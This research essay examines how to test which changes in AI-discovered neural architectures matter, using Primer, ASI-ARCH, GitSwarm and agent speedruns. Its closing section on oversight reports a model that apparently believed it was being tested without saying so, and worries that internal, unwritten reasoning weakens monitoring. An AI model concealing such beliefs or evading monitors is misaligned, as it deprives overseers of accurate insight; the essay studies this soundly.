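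Shapley values can also mislead. In the synergy case, each change gets $(0 + 0.10)/2 = 0.05$, almost the same as in the overlap case, even though the design needs both changes under synergy and only one under overlap. Reducing an architecture therefore also requires knowing how the changes interact.

*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) calculates the individual effects of hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm, and the interactions between them. A positive interaction indicates synergy and a negative one indicates redundancy. Wever and colleagues found some interactions among larger groups of settings, but single settings and small groups explained most of the improvement. If architectures behave similarly, which is far from certain, testing single changes and pairs would usually be enough.

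For the two changes in Primer-EZ, even this simple calculation isn't quite possible without an exact figure for squared ReLU alone.

### Ablation paths

Fawcett and Hoos used a method that needs fewer runs than computing Shapley values. It starts from the default configuration, tries each remaining change in turn, keeps the one that gives the best result, and repeats until it reaches the tuned configuration. They call the resulting sequence an ablation path. Each round tests changes on top of those already chosen, so the path shows where changes overlap, as when B adds only 0.01 once A is in.

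The path can depend on whether it starts from the default or the tuned configuration. In one case, a planning program called LPG was tuned for a family of problems called zenotravel. Starting from the default, the first two changes on the path gave 86% of the gain. On the path back from the tuned configuration, a different pair stood out, and that pair alone gave 88%. The two figures add up to well over 100%, so the pairs must overlap, and neither is the only explanation of the gain.

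Synergy is harder for this method because it picks the change that helps most at each step. In the same case, the setting hpar_cut_neighb has an effect only if another setting, vicinato, has certain values. On the path from the default, vicinato was the 25th change and lowered the average score from 3.39 to 3.38 seconds. The next change, hpar_cut_neighb, lowered it to 2.05. Together they were among the most important changes, but the method left them until late because changing vicinato alone barely helped. Fawcett and Hoos suggest testing such dependent settings together.

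In a third and larger interaction, on a different family of problems, changing a setting called ri_list by itself raised LPG's average score from about 30 seconds to 403. After seven other changes, the same change raised it only from 1.12 to 1.13. An insertion test would have made this change look very harmful, yet it did almost no harm in the tuned program.

Their main result, that one to four changes give more than 95% of the gain, also depends on how they scored the programs. For a logic solver called SPEAR, changing a single setting gave 99.92% of the gain. But the score counts every unsolved problem as 3,000 seconds, and the median time was about half a second before and after tuning. The setting mostly prevents failures, so the figure is little help in explaining what makes the solver fast on ordinary problems.

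A partial path can be more useful than the full design. LPG settings tuned for satellite problems scored 2,644 seconds on another family, depots, compared with 38 for the default. With only the first two changes on the satellite path, the score fell to 6.2. But on zenotravel, none of the partial paths that Fawcett and Hoos tried from other families beat the default. Still, the depots result is a good argument for reductions, because the changes left out may be the ones that fit only the original task.

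### The cost of testing combinations

For a design with eight changes, the approaches need the following numbers of designs:

| Approach | Designs to train |
| --- | --- |
| Insertion and removal tests | 16, plus the baseline and the full design |
| Every pair added to the baseline | 28 more |
| Ablation path in one direction | 36, plus the baseline |
| Every combination | 256 |

The path takes $8 + 7 + \dots + 1 = 36$ runs, and the last row takes $2^8 = 256$. Running each configuration five times to average out noise raises the single-change tests in the first row to 80 runs and the last row to 1,280.

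Testing every combination of changes is sometimes feasible. Training all 128 combinations of Primer's seven named changes five times, for 24 hours each, would take 15,360 chip-hours, a little over half the compute of the search itself. But at 537 million parameters, one run of the original T5 took 15,700 chip-hours, so training each combination just once would take about 2 million chip-hours.

Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects. If the result of one run has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about $1.4s$, and an interaction, which combines four runs, has a standard deviation of $2s$. Suppose $s = 0.02$ in the overlap example. One run per design would probably be enough to detect the interaction of −0.09, but not to distinguish the removal effect of 0.01 from noise. Measuring that effect with a standard error of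 0.005 would take 32 runs of each design.

### Squared ReLU and value residuals

Bhanded (2025), in *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion*, gives an example that involves one of Primer's two main changes. The model, a Transformer with 140 million parameters, generates images by starting from noise and gradually removing it. Bhanded combined many published improvements, including value residuals, which mix the attention values from the first block into those of each later block:

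$$\tilde{v}^{(\ell)} = \lambda\, v^{(0)} + (1-\lambda)\, v^{(\ell)}$$

The model learns the mixing weight $\lambda$. Bhanded trained each of two activations with and without value residuals, for four combinations in all. FID and KDD both measure how far the generated images are from real ones, so lower is better, while a higher Inception Score is better.

| Activation | Value residuals | FID | KDD | Inception Score |
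| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GELU | no | 4.02 | 0.364 | 193.5 |
| GELU | yes | 3.64 | 0.353 | 202.0 |
| Squared ReLU | no | 3.81 | 0.351 | 198.4 |
| Squared ReLU | yes | 3.81 | 0.355 | 195.1 |

An insertion test alone would have made squared ReLU look clearly beneficial. Squared ReLU improved FID by 0.21 on its own and value residuals improved it by 0.38, but the two together improved it by only 0.21. In the design with both, removing value residuals leaves FID unchanged, and replacing squared ReLU with GELU improves it by 0.17. The Shapley values for FID are 0.02 for squared ReLU and 0.19 for value residuals.

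Bhanded calls the two changes incompatible, suspects that they improve overlapping aspects of the model, and kept GELU with value residuals. Squared ReLU without value residuals scores slightly better on KDD, however, which Bhanded considers the more reliable measure. If overlap were the only problem, the combination should be about as good as value residuals alone, at 3.64, but it is worse. Either the changes interfere with each other or the difference is noise. Bhanded reports no repeated runs, so interference is plausible but not established.

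Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models with 1.2 billion parameters. Normalizing queries and keys raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.5 points, and selective attention, which learns to ignore distracting tokens, raised it by 0.4. Using both raised it by only 0.2. At 3 billion parameters, the gains were 1.4 and 1.1 points separately and 1.2 together. Runs of the smaller baseline varied by about 0.2 points, so the exact gains are uncertain, but they clearly didn't add up at either model size. Some changes do accumulate, as in Allen-Zhu's synthetic tasks, where adding Canon layers at one position helped and adding them at more positions helped further.

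### Gains that depend on scale

A change's value can also depend on the size of the training run. The best evidence for this comes from improvements made by people, so it is relevant to testing one change at a time but not to what architecture searches find.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to recover this gain through ablations in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They varied one component at a time and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss:

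| Change | Saving in compute |
| --- | --- |
| Normalizing before each sub-layer instead of after | 1.87 times |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 times |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 times |

They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, saved a factor of 7.9, which is a tiny part of 22,000.

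When researchers put four older components back into the Transformer at once, the separate results predicted a loss of efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but they measured 1.33. Using individual training curves instead of fitted ones gives 2.7, so the size of the discrepancy is uncertain. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in the Model T. These were mostly removal tests, so synergy would produce this pattern. Each test includes the benefit of parts that fit together, so multiplying the results counts that benefit several times.

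Gundlach and colleagues then trained each type of network at a range of sizes. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, the loss $\ell$ fell with compute as $C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM and $C^{-0.093}$ for the Transformer. Solving both for the compute needed to reach the same $\ell$ gives

$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{Transformer}}} \;\propto\; \ell^{\,1/0.093 - 1/0.067} \approx \ell^{-4.2}$$

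The Transformer's advantage grows as the target loss falls, from 7.9 times at the loss used in the ablations to 29 times at the lowest loss compared. The four newer Transformer components and Primer's changes all had little effect on the exponent.

Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the total gain is a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and amount of training data. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% gives a total between 485 and 35,860, though the two changes account for most of the gain across that range.

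The share could be even higher. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold efficiency gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, with estimates of 7 and 20 times.

A reduction based on small-scale ablations can therefore leave out a change that matters greatly in a large model. The opposite mistake is also possible, as Primer's 12X projection shows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up, and that work on fixed compute might produce methods suited to small training runs. A search that trains only small models would plausibly favor such small-scale methods too.

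### What a convincing reduction should report

- Insertion and removal results for every change. If they differ, there is overlap or synergy, and the important pairs need a test of their own.
- A joint test, in which researchers train the reduced design itself alongside the baseline and the full design. Adding or multiplying single results is no substitute. Primer-EZ has such a test, at up to 110 million parameters.
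- Results at several scales. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a design called HybridNorm, which changes where normalization happens, was one of only two modifications to pass a strict significance test at 1.2 billion parameters. At 3 billion, training failed with all three random seeds. Gains can also stay hidden at small scale, as they may have done with Canon layers.
- A tuned baseline. According to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), tuning just the learning rate of a commonly used baseline can make training of a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. That is as large as many of the savings that papers attribute to new designs.
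- Repeated runs, with the spread between them and the number of changes tested. Zhao and colleagues compared 19 modifications with one baseline. If none of them had any effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would still be about 62%.

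## Ablations of architectures found by language-model agents

Primer's search changed programs at random and kept the changes that worked. Many newer searches use language-model agents that read the results so far, write the code for a new design and explain why it should be better. Their designs can be as complicated as Primer, but tests of individual components are still rare. The paper on ASI-ARCH, one such system, describes 105 of its designs as state of the art, but the published results include no test that removes a component from any of them.

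### ASI-ARCH

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used about 20,000 GPU-hours to search for better linear models. The baseline was DeltaNet, which updates its memory like Gated DeltaNet but lacks the gate that lets old memory decay. In each round, one agent takes a high-scoring earlier design, reads notes on past experiments and published research, and writes a modified version and the motivation for the change. Other agents train the new design, fix errors and analyze the results.

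The search ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. The researchers retrained about 150 of these with 340 million parameters. At that size, the 105 reported designs all had a lower training loss and a higher benchmark average than Gated DeltaNet. The researchers then ran a final test on five of them with 1.3 billion parameters and 15 billion training tokens.

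| Model | Average accuracy on 14 benchmarks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaNet | 51.04 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet (best finalist) | 52.01 | 15.77 |
| The other four finalists | 51.11 to 51.79 | 16.05 to 16.65 |

The best design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, and Mamba2 gained 0.34. Xu and colleagues emphasize that the first gain is nearly three times the second, but this ratio means little because Mamba2's gain may be noise. If each benchmark score varied independently between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two 14-benchmark averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.4. Gated DeltaNet scored below DeltaNet, mostly because it did 6.6 points worse on one benchmark, BoolQ. Perplexity is less noisy, and all five finalists had lower perplexity than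 all three human designs, though one finalist beat Mamba2 by only 0.01.

So there is probably a real gain to explain, but on the same hardware the discovered designs processed 18 to 32% fewer training tokens per second than DeltaNet. The comparison doesn't account for this slowdown because it gives every model the same number of tokens, whereas Primer's search compared candidates after equal training time.

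### Which components recur in the best designs

All five finalists split the work among several parallel paths, such as a short-range path, a long-range path and the delta-rule memory, and weight them with learned gates. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each path its own gate, so that strengthening one path doesn't have to weaken the others. ("FIR" is a signal-processing term for a filter over a fixed window, such as a short convolution.)

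To see which components recur more widely, Xu and colleagues had a language model extract over 5,000 component names from the written motivations of all 1,773 designs. The 105 best designs relied mostly on gating and convolutions and rarely used unusual ideas, such as mechanisms inspired by physics.

This is weaker evidence than Wan and colleagues had for image cells. It is a count of what the agents wrote about their designs, and a component can appear in a motivation without contributing anything to the network. The designs are also not independent, because each new one starts from one of the ten best so far.

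The scoring may also have favored gates. The search ranked designs by

$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\big]$$

where the first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet, $\sigma$ limits the effect of very large improvements, and $J$ is a language model's opinion of the design's novelty, elegance and efficiency. The judge used a scale on which DeltaNet counted as 5 and Gated DeltaNet as 10. With those reference points, it might reward a gate even if the gate did nothing for the loss.

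### The missing removal tests

Instead of running removal tests, ASI-ARCH has an agent compare each design with its parent and siblings. Xu and colleagues describe this as approximating an ablation study without extra training runs. But related designs can differ in several components at once, and findings from models with 20 million parameters may not hold in larger ones. Of the 105 designs, the one with the lowest loss at 20 million parameters had the 16th-highest loss at 340 million.

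Real removal tests would have been cheap at the small size. The 1,773 experiments took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or 5.6 hours each. Removing five components, one at a time, from each of the five finalists would take 25 runs and about 140 GPU-hours. The search itself was unlikely to run such tests, because it rejects proposals that a language model considers superficial variants of earlier ones. A winning design with one part taken out could easily count as superficial. (The agents' instructions do suggest removing outdated features when adding new ones.)

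Much of ASI-ARCH's gain may come from local mixing, which accounted for most of Gated DeltaNet's lead over gated linear attention (GLA) in Allen-Zhu's experiments. The DeltaNet baseline already had short convolutions, but so did Allen-Zhu's linear models, and most of those still improved when more were added. Training DeltaNet with Canon layers seems especially worthwhile because it would show how much of the gain this simpler change can recover.

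A transfer experiment weakly supports this. Xu and colleagues had the system turn the patterns in its 105 best designs into general rules and apply those rules to other linear models with 340 million parameters. GLA gained 2.05 points, Mamba2 0.35 and HGRN2, another recurrent model, 0.14. GLA also gained the most from Canon layers in Allen-Zhu's experiments. But the rules combined routing, gating and stability measures, so the experiment can't show the effect of each one separately.

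### Ablations of the search system

Papers on agents often report ablations of the discovery system rather than the discovered network. Removing part of the system shows whether the search still finds good designs without it, but not which parts of those designs matter.

*From Memorization to Creativity* (2026) describes a language model that writes neural networks and is repeatedly fine-tuned on its successful ones. Removing the filter for near-duplicates reduced the number of distinct new designs from 455 to 220, and removing the repeated fine-tuning reduced it to one. The ablations in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) compare ways of dividing decisions between a language model and fixed rules, and the best results came from leaving very little to the language model.

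System ablations can still provide indirect evidence about designs. *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery* (2026) compares language-model planning with simple rules in a search for networks that solve physics equations. The two methods' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable on all five problems, even though the language model combined several families of components and the rules tended to produce designs drawn almost entirely from one. Combining families therefore wasn't necessary for accuracy, though on one problem a combined design matched the rules' accuracy with 2.5 times fewer parameters.

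The controls in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* come closer to testing the network, because they separate its architecture from its training recipe. In this system, a language model designs a network, and a conventional search then swaps its parts. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, the language model's first network had an error of 77.3%. Tuning only its training recipe lowered this to 68.4%, while the same number of trials that could also change the architecture lowered it to 45.1%. Searching the architecture as well gave better results than tuning the recipe alone on five of six tasks.

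That control measures the effect of the architecture as a whole but not of its individual parts. According to the paper, on a task about chess positions, the conventional search added gates to two networks that had none, and 3×3 depthwise convolutions to a Transformer. These components are again familiar, but their selection is only weak evidence that they help. The size of the gain is also uncertain. On the spherical images, the conventional search reduced the error by 6.4 points in the main run but by only 2.2 points on average over ten random seeds.

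### Two designs from GitSwarm

Shah, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *GitSwarm*, had groups of agents improve several language models by sharing code and results. One starting point was the Residual Matrix Transformer, which replaces the vector that blocks pass along with a matrix. Twelve agents worked on it for 72 hours with eight GPUs and combined six changes:

- removing a division that weakened attention scores in later layers
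- using the same embeddings for input and output tokens
- SwiGLU in the feed-forward layers
- learned mixing of attention scores across heads
- wider attention
- a mixer that adds gated copies of the memory from 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens earlier

The design lowered the loss on held-out text from 3.147 to 2.890 with the same amount of training data. A second group with four GPUs found a simpler design, with shared embeddings, SwiGLU and a deeper stack of 32 layers. Its loss was 2.894, so it achieved

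$$\frac{3.147 - 2.894}{3.147 - 2.890} = \frac{0.253}{0.257} \approx 0.98$$

of the larger design's gain. This isn't a reduction in the strict sense, because the simpler design is also deeper. But it shows that a model can reach almost the same loss without the more inventive changes. Shah and colleagues point out that half of the six changes are specific to the matrix memory, which was the kind of novelty they wanted. The second run makes it doubtful that this novelty was needed for the gain.

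The memory mixer also resembles a short convolution with gaps, so even one of the more inventive changes may be another form of local mixing. An agent had earlier tried, without success, to give each token access to the previous token's memory. About two days later, another agent read that result and reasoned that longer distances were still untested.

In a different task, the agents replaced a linear layer in a looped Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly, with a gated feed-forward network. This lowered the loss from 3.265 to 3.187. A control with a matched number of parameters reached 3.212, achieving about two thirds of that reduction. Extra parameters account for about two thirds of the gain if the control was the original network made larger, but about one third if it was the new design made smaller.

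### Architecture and other settings in 10,469 experiments

Agents can also spend most of their effort on numerical settings, such as the learning rate, and change little about the network. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, examined this in 10,469 experiments that two language-model agents ran over 27 days. The task was to detect collisions in dashcam videos. In each network, a fixed, pre-trained backbone turned video frames into features, and a smaller encoder learned to interpret the sequence.

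Li measured the share of the variation in results that the choice of backbone and encoder explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g\,(\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of one experiment, $\bar{y}$ is the overall average, and $\bar{y}_g$ is the average of the $n_g$ experiments with combination $g$. Among 838 experiments run after a series of bug fixes, architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores.

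The 94% depends heavily on which experiments the agents chose to run. When Li took ten experiments from each combination, the share fell to 50%. That is still far more than chance would produce, but it means other settings account for as much of the variation as architecture does.

Most of the effect also came from the backbone. V-JEPA 2, which was trained on video while its main competitors were trained on still images, appeared in all 100 of the best experiments. Among experiments that used it, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation. The agents' most important architectural decision was therefore to pick a suitable pre-trained model, which is useful but quite different from inventing a new kind of layer.

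Li found a similar pattern on a second collision dataset, where architecture explained 75% of the variation and a different backbone performed best. The 75% is unreliable because it comes from only 31 experiments. With 31 experiments and 12 combinations, for instance, pure noise would appear to explain 11/30, or 37%, of the variation on average.

### Agents that improve training recipes

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment that included removal tests, though not of an architecture. The company let two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, compete in a track of the speedrun that fixes the network and the data. Entrants may change only the optimizer, the initial weights and related settings to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible. The agents made about 10,000 runs and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

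The agents did this mainly by combining and tuning published methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. They also needed new human records to keep improving. Claude Code, for instance, built its best recipe around a method that a human contributor had published during the competition, and it found that method only because the researchers had restarted the agent.

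The researchers then ran removal tests on the agents' best recipes and dropped unnecessary components. For the record recipe, they also let the agent retune some settings. This pruning saved about 20 steps, a third of the final lead over the human record, because some components had been harmful. The agents rarely tried removing anything unprompted, which Prime Intellect attributes to their not understanding well how components interact.

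Results from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project are more encouraging about how changes interact, but less well documented. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy let an agent run 700 experiments on a small language model over two days. The agent found 20 improvements, and applying all of them to a larger model made its training 11% faster. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a secondhand account, the improvements were additive. Applying the changes to the larger model is a useful test of them together, but the total speedup doesn't show whether all 20 were necessary.

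AI agents have also contributed to the speedrun tracks that allow changes to the network. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, counted four recent contributions credited to agents as of April 2026.

### Testing the agents' stated reasons

Primer's search produced no explanations for its changes, so people had to supply them afterwards. Language-model agents usually write a reason beside each change. This makes their designs easier to read, but a plausible reason can be wrong, and an agent can give one for a change that does nothing. Each reason is best treated as a hypothesis. If removing a change from the final design makes no difference, the claim that the change matters in that design is false.

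Removing a change can refute the claim that it helps, but confirming why it helps takes a more specific experiment. *AutoScientists* (2026) lists accepted changes to nanochat, Karpathy's small language-model project, with their measured effects and the agents' reasons. One change narrowed the attention window in some layers, which lowered the loss by 0.00052 bits per byte. The agents attributed the gain to speed, since the model could complete 2.8% more training steps. To test this, researchers could train with the narrow window but keep the old number of steps. If the gain remained, speed would not explain it.

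The log can also prevent a wrong explanation of why a change helped. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded a hypothesis, a code change and a result for each of 1,197 trials. In one trial on nanochat, an agent replaced a mix of short and long attention windows with long ones throughout. According to the log, it was trying to remove a bottleneck in the attention code. Later trials used the time saved to train on more data, which improved the benchmark score. Someone who saw only the final network might credit the improvement to the wider view of the text.

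Most of the agents' ideas did not improve the result. Ning and colleagues report 45 improvements and 592 valid trials without one, a success rate of about 7%. That rate is reasonable for a search, since each idea has to beat the best recipe so far. But it shows that an agent's confident reason for trying an idea is weak evidence that the idea will work.

Of these projects, *Rehearse* (2026) comes closest to testing the agents' predictions. Its language model proposes several changes, predicts their outcomes and runs the most promising one. After 30 experiments on nanochat, the system had reduced the loss by 8.9%, compared with 3.3% for a version that proposed one idea at a time. The full system also remembered earlier results, but the paper attributes the faster early progress to choosing among proposals by their predicted outcomes. Proposing several ideas and running the first gave no advantage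 by the end of the search. The predictions therefore seem to help identify which changes will work. They could do so even if the model's reasons for them were wrong, so these results don't show whether its stated reasons match the measured effects.

The agents' conclusions after an experiment need checking as well. In the looped Transformer task, an agent proposed the winning change early, but the group rejected it after a test on only 128 examples. Other agents tested it again on 512 examples and reversed the decision. Shah and colleagues found that the smaller test had ranked 5 of 12 pairs of models incorrectly, compared with 1 of 12 for the larger one.

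A more basic problem in Li's experiments was that, for a time, the code that ran left out some components the agents had specified. The agents could select focal loss, which gives difficult examples more weight, but the program didn't apply it. The program also averaged the features over time even when the agents had selected learned attention. The agents didn't notice these bugs, and people eventually found them. Removal tests could have exposed both, because removing a component that never ran doesn't change the results.

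## Consequences for keeping AI-designed AI legible

A removal test can reveal that a component never ran, but people who oversee AI-designed AI also need to know what a design does differently, why that helps and why the search chose it. The work on Primer and the image cells is encouraging about identifying what a design does differently, but much less so about explaining why it works or why the search chose it.

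### An opaque search can have a simple product

People can understand Primer-EZ without following 25,000 candidates because it consists of just a squaring step and a short convolution. A programmer can add these to a Transformer in a few lines and test them separately. Developers have done this, and AI agents now build on the result. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had agents improve a small language model from Karpathy's autoresearch project. The model's feed-forward layers already used squared ReLU.

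A reduction also gives people a simpler design to use in place of the original. Anyone who builds Primer-EZ doesn't have to explain the oddities of Primer's full program, such as the multiplications by −1.12, because Primer-EZ omits them. This helps oversight because an instruction with no effect on perplexity might still affect something that nobody measured, and leaving it out is easier than proving it harmless.

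If the simpler design is slightly worse, it needs more compute to match the full one. Suppose a discovered design lowers the loss by 4% and its reduction keeps 95% of that gain. The reduced design then has a loss about 0.2% higher than the full one. On the reference curve that Loshchilov and Ginsburg use, where loss is proportional to $C^{-0.054}$, it needs about $1.002^{1/0.054} \approx 1.04$ times as much compute to reach the same loss. That is a small increase for a design that people can explain, but in a very large training run it might be enough to make a developer keep the full version.

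People can't tell from the finished code why the search selected that design. Searches can favor designs that train fast over designs that perform best after full training, and finding out whether this happened takes separate experiments.

### From finding a change to explaining it

A reduction identifies the changes that matter but not the reason they matter. So and colleagues published Primer's convolution in 2021. The detailed account of why short convolutions help came in 2025 from Allen-Zhu, who didn't know about Primer at the time, so the reduction didn't even prompt the explanation. The account has kept growing since then. The third version of the paper adds an explanation of how convolutions help models learn multi-step reasoning, based on a talk from January 2026. (Part of the answer was available earlier. The 2022 design H3 introduced its short convolution as a "shift-SSM", and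 shifting information to the next token is much of what such a convolution does.)

Publishing the reduction didn't make it common knowledge either. According to Allen-Zhu, a reviewer for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected the paper because the results were "too surprising to be true", even though So and colleagues had long since reported gains from a similar convolution. The reviewer's doubt was partly understandable, since the gains on the synthetic tasks are much larger than Primer's gains in perplexity. Squared ReLU has gone unexplained for even longer than the convolution did, and researchers still don't agree on why it beats plain ReLU.

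People can use a change without knowing why it works, as NVIDIA does with squared ReLU. An explanation is useful for predicting where else the change will help or when it will stop helping. Someone who had only the Primer reduction would put the convolution inside attention, where the search put it. But if the convolution works by passing information between neighboring tokens, it should also help outside attention, and Allen-Zhu found that it does. Nobody had a theory that predicted how little squared ReLU would add to a model with gated units, so finding that out took more training runs.

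One can object that human designs have the same problem. Shazeer, for instance, had no explanation for the success of gated units. A delay between finding and explanation is therefore nothing new, but AI could greatly increase the number of unexplained changes in use at the same time. If people eventually explain every change, the backlog settles at

$$\text{unexplained changes} = \text{new changes per year} \times \text{years to explain one}$$

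If each useful change takes four years to explain, discovering one a year leaves about four unexplained changes in use at any time, and discovering 20 a year leaves about 80. The backlog stays small only if explanation speeds up along with discovery.

### Would less familiar designs reduce as well?

The designs that people have reduced so far may be unusually easy to reduce, partly because the searches worked with human material. Primer's search started from the Transformer, and the image-cell searches could only arrange parts that people had designed. Searches with language models also tend to draw on human designs. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* reports that letting the search reuse modules extracted from earlier research substantially improved results on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. A search that assembles known parts is likely to return something people recognize, as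 happened with the PrimSkip pattern.

Publication may add to the bias, because finding that two simple changes explain nearly all of a design's gains makes a better paper than finding that forty changes each contribute a little. This effect hasn't been measured, since nobody seems to have counted the failed attempts at reduction. The 105 best designs from ASI-ARCH don't help, because they can't be classed as successes or failures without removal tests. A fair estimate of how often reduction works would require researchers to try to reduce a random sample of discovered designs and publish every result.

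Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on broader searches. They gave agents nine separate goals, such as fewer weights, less memory or faster text generation, and required the model to stay below a fixed level of error. The searches produced 32 distinct findings, many of them close to recent human research, while Karpathy's original search, which aimed only at a lower loss, had found two architectural changes. But the agents again started from a working Transformer, and the winning programs combine many changes whose separate effects the researchers didn't measure.

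At least one of the findings would probably defeat a simple insertion test. To save weights, agents stored a single Transformer block and ran it eight times, with learned gains $\alpha_\ell$ and $\beta_\ell$ for each depth $\ell$:

$$u = h + \alpha_\ell\,\text{Attn}(h) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_{\text{next}} = u + \beta_\ell\,\text{MLP}(u)$$

In an ordinary Transformer, these gains add nothing to what the network can compute, because each block has its own output matrices, which can absorb them. In the looped version, all depths share the same matrices, so the gains let the model behave differently at each depth. Adding the gains to the baseline would therefore make them look useless, even though removing them from the looped design might do real harm. The design is still easy to understand because it has only two main ideas, but they need to be tested together.

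In a later search, Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of the earlier findings and asked it to improve model quality directly, with up to an hour of training per candidate. The error fell from 0.9295 to 0.9112 bits per byte at the same model size. An early step produced 56% of that improvement by sharing one table of value embeddings (vectors that add information about each token to the attention values) and redistributing capacity among the feed-forward layers. Further changes to where the capacity and the embeddings go gave another 38%, and splitting each feed-forward layer into two half-width ones gave the last 5% or so. These shares depend on the order of the steps, so they aren't a proper reduction, but they suggest that much of the gain comes from a few ideas.

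Newer models may produce less familiar components. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models design experiments for eight machine-learning problems, then used another model to classify 540 of the submitted solutions. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined known components, and some changed the structure of a component. None contained an invented component, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs or any of the human experts' submissions. But while no model before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made structural changes in more than one in 30 submissions, such changes have become more common since.

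An unfamiliar component can still be simple. In one experiment, Real and colleagues' search over simple mathematical operations usually produced algorithms that compute the learning rate from the average of the network's weights. This change is short and separable, but the researchers couldn't explain why the search kept producing it. From this limited evidence, more open-ended searches seem likely to make changes harder to explain before they make designs harder to reduce.

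### Readable code and unreadable weights

Even a complete explanation of an architecture leaves most of the trained model unexplained. Primer-EZ differs from the Transformer by a few lines of code, but the largest model in the Primer experiments had 1.9 billion learned weights. Architecture determines which computations are possible and occasionally guarantees something about the model's behavior. The causal mask, for example, prevents a language model from using later text. But two models with identical code can behave very differently after training on different data, and nobody can tell from the code whether a model will deceive its users.

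Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to do for a network's weights roughly what a reduction does for an architecture, by splitting the network into understandable components and describing how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team has shifted toward research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes.

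*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for translating a model's internal activity into words. One language model describes a vector from inside the target model, and a second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the vector, but it does not explicitly reward faithfulness or readability. The method helped uncover cases where Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed their case studies with independent methods. Like an agent's stated reason for a design change, the description is a hypothesis that needs separate testing.

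Knowing the architecture can make the weights somewhat easier to study. For example, a convolution on the keys can do the copying step of recall, which otherwise takes an extra attention layer. A researcher who looked for that step only in the attention weights might miss it.

But a change of a few easily readable lines of code could also make the trained model harder to monitor, by letting it do more of its reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey writes that Anthropic and others are increasingly worried that people will catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because more of the reasoning happens internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Allen-Zhu tested this kind of unwritten reasoning in small models and found that convolutions let them take two to four times as many steps.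 We don't yet know whether convolutions do the same in large models, or whether that would make monitoring harder in practice.

### The cost of keeping up with agents

The compute needed for a reduction depends on the number of changes and repeated runs, not on the number of candidates in the search, so as searches get more efficient, reductions take more compute relative to them. The table compares Primer's search with one of the searches by Chen and colleagues, which trained each candidate for 10 minutes. It assumes that every change gets an insertion test and a removal test, that each design is run five times, and that the agent's winning program contains ten changes.

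| | Primer's search | One agent search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | about 25,000 | up to 100 |
| Compute for the search | 27,500 chip-hours | 17 GPU-hours |
| Changes to test | 6 | 10 |
| Compute for the tests | 1,680 chip-hours | 18 GPU-hours |
| Tests as a share of the search | 6% | about 110% |

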